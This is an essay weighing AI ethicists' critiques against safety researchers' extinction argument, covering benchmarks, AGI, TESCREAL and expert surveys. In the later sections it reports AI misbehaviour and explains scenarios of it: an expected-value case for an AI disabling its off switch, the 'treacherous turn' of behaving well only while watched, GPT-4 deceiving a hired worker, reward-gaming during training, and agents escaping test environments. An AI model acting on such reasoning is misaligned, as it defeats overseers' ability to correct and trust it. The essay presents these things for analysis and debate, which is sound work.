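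The evidence therefore supports a narrower warning than the slogan. A model's output can be more reliable than a person's when an independent program checks every step, but without such a check, a reader has little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds.

### What Bender and Gebru say in 2026

Bender has not changed her position. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview published on 7 November, she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text but that none exists. She described a chatbot's output as remixed text. She did not mention the Navier–Stokes result, which was then two months old. Alpöge announced his proof two weeks after the interview.

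She mainly blamed design. Companies make their programs use "I", hire people to write sample dialogues, and show moving dots while an answer is on its way, as if somebody were typing. She recommended going to the source, for example by checking a shop's closing time on its own website rather than in a search engine's AI summary, which is sometimes wrong. Bender and Nanna Inie have also proposed changes in vocabulary. Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* (2026) lists some, such as "automatic transcription" in place of "speech recognition", and "input" and "output" in place of "prompt" and "response".

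Gebru told Duran on 5 November that "magical machine gods don't exist", and complained that journalists then asked her how she knew. The Riemann proof doesn't contradict her claim. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought Alpöge's account helped to dispel "this idea of the machine god" because it showed AI working "more like a tool", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. But denying that a system is a god doesn't establish how much it can do, since a tool can also be extremely powerful.

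Bender can consistently maintain that there is no mind behind a proof that Lean has verified, because no benchmark tests for communicative intent and so no score could prove her wrong. For the same reason, she can't use the absence of a mind to predict which tasks a model will fail. Bender and Koller did make such a prediction in 2020, when they expected that a system trained on form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Systems with broader training have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and "remixed text" is a poor description of how they did it.

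## Whether general intelligence is a sound goal for research

Several ethicists argue that "general intelligence" is too vague a goal for anyone to measure progress towards it or to test the result for safety. A model's ability to prove theorems does not make the goal a sensible one. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also argue that the wish to build AGI descends from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

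### What a benchmark can measure

A benchmark combines a set of test data with a metric, a rule that turns a system's answers into a score. The best-known criticism of benchmarks for general ability is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021). Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

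Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks work well for narrow tasks. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and DARPA, the American military research agency, established a common method for testing speech recognition and translation programs. Competitors trained their programs on the same public data, and a referee scored them on the same task. The test was valid if it resembled the job people wanted the computer to do.

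Later benchmarks were more ambitious. One of the creators of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". The creators of GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, presented it as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that the makers of such collections used whatever tasks they had at hand, rather than choosing them based on a theory of vision or language. The problem is one of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

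A finite test can support general conclusions when it samples a known population, as when a pollster estimates the views of a whole country from a thousand people. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can say what a benchmark is a sample of. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and discuss only single skills such as vision, but their argument applies more strongly to a system that is supposed to have every skill. The steep rise in scores on unfamiliar problems is good evidence that models have become more broadly able, but it doesn't show how close they are to general intelligence, because nobody has defined everything that it includes.

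### Systems that do not work

A more basic complaint is that debate about AI often assumes the products work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) begins with people harmed by products that did not work. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transport authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

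Raji and colleagues searched a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether somebody is a criminal
- engineering failures, such as design mistakes or missing safety features
- failures after release, when the system meets conditions, attacks or users that its designers did not expect
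- failures of communication, when a vendor invents or exaggerates what the product can do

They chose to classify failures because they could not find a satisfactory definition of "works". Defining it as fitness for the intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible. A product may meet the vendor's specification and still not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad a standard because it includes every ethical complaint.

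Raji and colleagues also criticise other critics. They borrow the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims in order to warn against its power. One example is the widespread fear that the firm Cambridge Analytica could steer voters with personality profiles, when its product was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores. They put the fear of losing control of a superintelligent machine in the same category and call it "extremely premature".

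Their criticism also applies to research on bias. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects each group at a similar rate, but rarely check whether its scores predict who will do the job well. A program that picked applicants at random would pass the first check. Most of the hiring audits discussed earlier compared groups this way, so even a reassuring result doesn't show that an employer should use the software.

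The 283 cases can't show how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues selected them for having failed. The cases also predate ChatGPT, and current models do many things that vendors only claimed older products could do. But a buyer still has to find out whether a product works before weighing its benefits against its risks.

### Testing a system with no defined scope

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their history of AGI. Engineers test a product under "standard operating conditions", which they can determine only if they know what the product is for. AGI is supposed to serve every purpose, so no engineer could list the conditions under which to test it. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, however careful its builders are. *Stop treating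 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), repeats the argument and gives an example of how AGI is advertised, the promise of a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a clinic in Wales wants software that turns doctors' spoken Welsh into written notes. The specification is short: given a recording of an adult dictating Welsh in a quiet room, the program must produce the same words in the same order. Researchers measure this with the word error rate:

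word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The testers record 20,000 words from 100 doctors from different parts of Wales, none of whom supplied training data. If the program gets 600 words wrong, leaves out 250 and adds 150, the error rate is 1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5%. The clinic might accept up to 6% overall and 8% for any one regional accent, and set a much stricter limit for drug names and doses.

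Now suppose the clinic gives its patients a general assistant.

| | Speech recogniser for Welsh | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Recorded Welsh in, the same words out | A helpful and harmless answer to any request |
| Test | Word error rate on new recordings of the intended users | Answers to whatever requests the testers think of |
| Failure | The text differs from what the speaker said | Depends on what the user needed, and raters may disagree |

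A patient who asks an assistant for help with her mother's tablets may want a leaflet explained, a timetable drawn up or a dose changed, and each of these tasks would need its own test. An answer could be entirely accurate and still fail because the assistant should have told her to ring a doctor.

Defenders of general systems can reply that nobody needs to test every use at once. If the clinic used a general model only for dictation, it could measure the word error rate the same way, whatever else the model could do. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit tested each use separately. American regulators also judge medical software by its use, and Raji and colleagues themselves praise the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on AI in such software for their emphasis on performance.

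Testing a general system for a particular job works when a company fixes the use in advance and blocks other requests. It doesn't work for a public chatbot or an agent with wide permissions, because users choose what to do with these after testing. Buyers would also have to do the testing themselves. They may not know how to design a test, and they would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that nobody can certify a general system as safe for everything, but wrong if they mean that nobody can show it is safe enough for a particular job.

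### AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin and his 15 co-authors, who include Margaret Mitchell, object to AGI as an aim even if no company ever builds it. They list six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term for different things and so appear to agree on a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments whose results can support almost any claim.
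- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as intelligence as purely technical, although it depends on political and ethical values.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: the people whom AI will affect, and experts from other fields, have no part in setting the goals.

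Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use Gurnee and Tegmark's work, described earlier, on estimating the locations of places from a model's internal activity as their example of bad science. They cite critics who think the vagueness of the term "world model" let Gurnee and Tegmark claim too much. The estimates may be sound, but people who agree about them can still disagree about whether they amount to a model of the world.

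OpenAI illustrates the first and fourth traps. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 the press reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls this logic "straightforwardly commercial". A company could meet the profit definition without meeting the charter's by making $100 billion from software that does only one kind of work.

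Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They also discuss the best alternative to their view, which is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. One group of researchers, for example, has proposed levels of AGI, each linked to particular risks, modelled on the standard levels of automation in cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid some of the traps, but reply that people usually want AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that words such as "intelligence" would encourage hype however carefully anyone defined them. They also suspect that the ARC tests, which include the unfamiliar games described earlier, mostly encourage companies to chase high scores.

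Blili-Hamelin and colleagues document each trap with examples, but they don't compare laboratories that pursue AGI with others, so their evidence doesn't show that the goal makes the traps worse. A vague ambition can also lead to precise work. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are working towards very general systems, and their models have produced proofs exact enough for a computer to check. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as hard to define as AGI. Their argument about money is more convincing. When most of the field's computing power serves a single goal, other promising ideas get little of it, and a few companies decide what that goal means.

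### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and Torres use a history of ideas to explain why people pursue a goal that is so hard to define. They say the race to build AGI is driven by seven linked ideologies, for which they use the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres explains that they invented the acronym because they kept having to list the same beliefs for one influential person after another. Torres was a longtermist for many years before turning against the movement.

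Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to influence who had children, so that traits considered desirable would spread over many generations. The second arose after genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. They place transhumanism, which they regard as the backbone of the bundle, in this second wave. The website Globaia, which has published an outline of their paper, gives evidence for each ideology.

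| Ideology | Central idea | Evidence that Gebru and Torres offer |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
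| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon transform the world | Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and remake it | Ben Goertzel, co-author of the first book on AGI, wanted to create "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Prominent members cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ, with approval |
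| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

Gebru and Torres also point to a shared story about the end of the world. In Jaiswal's summary of the paper (2025), utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin": AGI will solve every problem if its builders get it right and destroy everyone if they don't. Gebru made the same point in her November interview with Duran, describing the coded message as a promise of utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and a threat of apocalypse if they don't.

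The critics claim that these ideologies made AGI a leading goal and brought old prejudices about intelligence with them. They don't claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs or knows where they came from. At Truthdig, Gebru conceded that rationalists and effective altruists don't have to be transhumanists.

Some of this evidence is strong. The scoring system, for instance, shows that at least one important organisation experimented with ranking people by IQ. But an idea's bad origin doesn't make it false. Galton also introduced statistical correlation, which researchers now use to study discrimination. A history can explain why people find a goal attractive and show which prejudices to look for in their work, but Gebru and Torres need the engineering argument to establish that AGI is impossible or unsafe.

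The history also starts too late to explain the whole ambition. Raji and colleagues trace the wish for a general-purpose machine partly to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and colleagues proposed in the late 1950s. The first organised transhumanist group, the Extropy Institute, opened about thirty years later, in 1988. Gebru also sees traces of eugenics in early AI, but she told Torres that she found the "direct link" only when she read Goertzel. Companies may now pursue AGI mainly for money. To show that the ideologies drive the race, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that companies would have chosen different goals without those ideologies.

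Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objects that the acronym TESCREAL groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of people whom AI could have saved. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. But American Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections and free speech, and nobody would predict a politician's votes from that. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that most of the quarrel is about facts, since whether a person worries more about AI than about climate change depends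 on whether they believe AI might wipe out humanity within thirty years.

Torres has an answer to the first objection. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. On this view, they disagree only about how dangerous it is to get there. But that disagreement matters more for policy than the shared vision does. Gebru's coded message fits people who run AI companies and say that only they can be trusted with the technology, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it.

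Other critics object to how people use the label. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains that the label encourages readers to attribute the worst views of any member to everyone in the bundle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give an example of an oversimplified story about each side: that AI safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism, and that ethicists deny what AI can do.

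### The case for task-specific systems

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". In a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’*, Gebru called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and described trying to build AGI as "an inherently unsafe practice". The Parrots paper advises collecting only as much data as a team can document. Together, these recommendations amount to a programme of small systems, each built for a known purpose and with the help of the people who will use it.

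Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori to transcribe decades of recordings of native speakers. No large company offered one. In 2018 it ran a competition in which community groups read sentences aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku trained the recogniser on these recordings and kept control of the data, so that outside companies could not use it without permission. It knew who the speakers were, what they had agreed to and what the program was for. Speakers of the language could also judge the result themselves.

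The project succeeded partly because many people cared about one language and gave their time. Repeating it for every language and every task would take a lot of work, whereas a general model can offer some help with thousands of tasks that nobody has built a separate program for. Google's translation models improved most for languages with little training text because they learned from many languages at once.

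A defined task doesn't guarantee a good system either. Michigan's fraud detector had a single defined task, and so did the tenant-screening software that wrongly gave Davone Jackson an arrest record. According to Raji and colleagues, that error left him and his daughter living in a motel room for nearly a year. These failures were easier to prove than a general assistant's would be, since everyone could agree on what the software should have reported. Even so, the victims waited a long time for the errors to be corrected. A narrow scope makes a proper test possible, but someone still has to run it and have the power to withdraw a product that fails.

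Some people who fear loss of control make a similar proposal. Anthony Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru and her Parrots co-authors rejected. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, and calls for "powerful, trustworthy AI tools" instead. Aguirre would allow far more powerful tools than Gebru has in mind, and his main reason is the risk of losing control, which she considers overblown.

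## The argument that AI could cause human extinction

Aguirre's fear of losing control rests on an argument that Nick Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* and that other safety researchers have since revised. The mathematician Olle Häggström, of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, gives a short version in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that people can build a machine far better than themselves at the kinds of thinking needed to seize control of the world, and that they may do so fairly soon. Unless its makers take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Many safety researchers add that AI could speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake.

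### Machines more capable than people

Häggström starts by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through slow trial and error, and that it would be strange if the result were the best possible design. If thinking is a form of information processing, engineers should be able to match the brain and then improve on it, especially since they can study it as a model. Häggström considers it extremely speculative to claim that only living things can be intelligent.

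The date is much less certain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy compared trends in computing with estimates of the brain's computing power, and her median date for AI that transforms the world was about 2050. By 2024 many people at the leading laboratories expected it within ten years. Häggström admits that models are hard to compare with people, because each is better at some things, but he thinks it reckless to conclude from this uncertainty that such AI must be decades away.

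Häggström argues that a program can get people to act for it, in reply to the common objection that a language model only produces text and robots are still clumsy. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers had it ask a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the model told the worker that it had poor eyesight. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, but fears that a more capable model could deceive people systematically.

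### Goals that nobody chose

Developers don't write a language model's goals into it, and they can't easily inspect what training has produced. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers "grow" such systems rather than design them, and that the goals set in training will no longer matter once a system can rewrite itself.

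The customer-service program described at the start shows how training can go wrong unnoticed. If its developers reward it only when a tester confirms that a complaint has been resolved, the program might learn to resolve complaints or to satisfy testers. Both would earn the same reward in training, and the difference would appear only when nobody was checking.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct a machine's goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including people, into material for paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that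 they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know exactly what people consider wrong and still not act on that knowledge.

This reply shows only that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that it probably would. Häggström adds that only a tiny share of possible goals put human welfare first, and that even a small error in specifying human values could be disastrous. But companies train models on human writing and human ratings, which should favour goals that people recognise, rather than choosing at random from all possible goals. How reliably this works is a question for experiments, and Häggström concedes that nobody has strictly proved this premise. He also says that no laboratory has presented a convincing plan for getting the goals right.

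### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Safety researchers call the next step instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal is, some intermediate goals will usually help it achieve that goal, such as staying in operation, gaining resources, improving its own abilities and keeping its final goal unchanged.

A simple calculation shows why a system might resist being switched off. Suppose that it assigns a value of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to being stopped first. Let q be the probability that somebody will stop it, and c the cost of disabling the switch. Then

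expected value of leaving the switch alone = 1 − q

expected value of disabling it = 1 − c

The system does better by disabling the switch whenever q, its chance of being stopped, is greater than c, the cost of doing so. If q is 10% and c is 0.01, leaving the switch alone has a value of 0.90 and disabling it has a value of 0.99. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so the result is the same for curing a disease as for making paperclips.

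The calculation assumes that the system is certain its task is worth doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, examines a system that lacks this certainty. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the system goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets a well-informed person stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, so it has a reason to leave the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the system becomes certain of its goal, and shrinks if the person often judges badly. Developers would still have to train the system to have the right kind of doubt, which raises the same problem as the previous premise.

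Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with goals unlike ours might behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety, and the theory is hard to test because safe and dangerous systems would both behave well. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a model's internal activity or failed attempts at deception. AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, though people disagree about what this shows.

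### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), people often leave out his condition that the machine would have to remain controllable enough. The same work describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at finding more. The work cautions that such results don't yet demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

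The dispute over this acceleration is about whether AI becomes better at research faster than the research becomes harder. In an invented example, the first improvement takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, five improvements take about 23 months, and the last takes about three weeks. Safety tests that take three months would then fall several versions behind. If each improvement instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy ones come first or experiments need more computing power, the same five take more than 13 years.

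Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the process, Common Dreams reports. The extinction argument doesn't strictly require automated research, because a machine could also become dangerous over several decades. Fast improvement mainly leaves less time to correct mistakes.

### Why the argument doesn't need consciousness or malice

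In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about. A chess program reliably finds moves that protect its king, though it has no feelings about winning. Likewise, the paperclip machine would harm people because they are in its way or because it can use their resources, not because it hates them. Even if Bender is right that no mind lies behind a model's words, the argument is unaffected as long as the system can plan and act effectively.

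Häggström recommends the Production Web, a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, to readers who find the paperclip scenario too cartoonish. In it, companies hand more and more decisions to AI until automated firms trade mostly with one another. Each firm does what its owners once asked for, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

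The argument is weakest in the step from loss of control to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: the death of everyone, the loss of civilisation and the loss of human power over the future. Even a terrible disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why safeguards and recovery would both fail. One possible answer is that a single act, such as releasing an engineered virus, could start a process that continues without the AI. But people who accept all the earlier premises can still disagree about how likely loss of control is to end in extinction.

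### Where its defenders differ

Bostrom's book predates today's language models and argues mainly from the goals a machine could have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the methods companies now use, and conclude that superhuman AI built this way would kill everyone. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by air strike to enforce limits on computing power.

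Geoffrey Hinton is less certain. He told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was not unreasonable, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He listed ways AI could kill people, including new viruses and cyberattacks, and thought it could cause chaos "just by talking to people". Yoshua Bengio worries most about agency, according to International Business Times, meaning systems that act instead of only answering questions. On that view, the danger depends partly on whether companies choose to build such systems.

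Other researchers' estimates vary just as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave no number in the remarks Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

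| Person | Estimate | Event and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction, with no period stated |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | "Everyone dies" | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods |

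Because these statements concern different events, periods and conditions, an average of them would mean nothing.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known evidence on wider opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Asked for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%.

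The answers varied widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. Researchers who give high estimates are not always pessimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 68.3% of researchers in the 2023 round thought superhuman AI more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

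Researchers worried even more about some of the harms that ethicists study. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents were split over the pace of development, with 34% wanting it faster, 34% slower and 29% unchanged, but 72% wanted more safety research.

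Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by pointing out that four different wordings gave similar answers. The answers are therefore consistent, but every wording still suggested a disaster to the respondents. A separate study avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that the results are compatible, because a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

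Wording affected the answers about timing. The median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of all occupations. Doing every task seems to include doing every job, so the 56-year gap is a reason to distrust precise forecasts from the same people.

The sample is another problem, since 90% of those invited didn't answer. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but it couldn't know what nonrespondents believed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The latest round probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less. In an extreme case of self-selection, people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject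 at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

Newer surveys don't settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but "catastrophe" included losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" doesn't have to mean extinction.

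These probabilities aren't based on past cases, because there are none. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they can't establish how large it is.

### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people a survey about the beliefs behind such numbers and received 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms.

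Field identifies two clusters of opinion. In one, people regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, people regard advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are groups of statements that tended to receive similar answers, so they don't show that experts divide neatly into two camps. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

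Only 21% of respondents in Field's survey knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. It may also arise partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

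Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed participants' opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the argument, though reading a short text is not equivalent to months of study, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

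### What safety researchers say about the ethicists

Safety researchers seldom dispute that the harms ethicists study are real. Häggström says those he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' actual work. Hinton considers machines that might replace us a more serious threat than discrimination, but says discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the remark about urgency when they quoted Hinton. He also agrees with the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that users could make ChatGPT produce racist slurs because companies didn't know how to control their AI, the same problem that safety researchers fear.

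Their main complaint is that ethicists reject the extinction argument without saying which premise is false. Häggström cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who called the danger a "ghost story", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell), who called it "just science fiction". He replies that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. Bristow and colleagues list similar complaints, including that ethicists use labels such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" in place of arguments. They also report the ethicists' objection that safety researchers don't explain how AI would cause extinction and assign probabilities to it without evidence. That objection has some force, because losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction.

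Safety researchers also think ethicists underrate what AI can do. According to Bristow and colleagues, they say that dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect" ignores the possibility that companies will turn them into autonomous agents. Bender and Koller's prediction about the octopus failed, which supports this objection, at least against the critics who made such predictions.

Häggström also suggests psychological reasons for the ethicists' doubts. Some may have joked about the Terminator films so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. Others, he thinks, interpret every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He partly blames his own side, since talk of people living millions of years from now can make the danger seem remote. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay.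 It also does little to show who is right, because an ethicist could just as easily suggest psychological reasons why other people fear extinction.

The ethicists do offer arguments. Bender and Koller gave reasons to doubt that training on text leads to understanding, and Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose. But neither argument refutes the premises about goals and control. If Gebru and Torres are right about testing, a company could build a general system and not find out in time that it was dangerous, which is much of what Bostrom feared.

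## Why the ethicists doubt superintelligence and the control problem

Critics have made most of their objections to the extinction argument in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, which rarely leave room to spell out premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops these objections rigorously, so they reconstructed the most popular ones step by step. They concluded that none gives a compelling reason to neglect the danger. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the reconstructions show readers which premises the team disputes.

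### The people behind the machine

In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, Gebru used the example of a collapsed bridge. Investigators ask who designed it, who approved the steel and who skipped the inspections, not what the bridge wanted. Talk of machines that decide, rebel or escape treats the product as the main actor and leaves out its makers. *Warnings Ignored*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes Gebru's complaint that people who credit a system with its own agency are "asking the machine to be ethical".

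After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who has written a history of people refusing machines, similarly said in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that Anthropic itself had produced the conditions under which an agent goes rogue. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* likewise argues that the best answer to the warnings is to challenge their framing rather than their numbers. It accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand.

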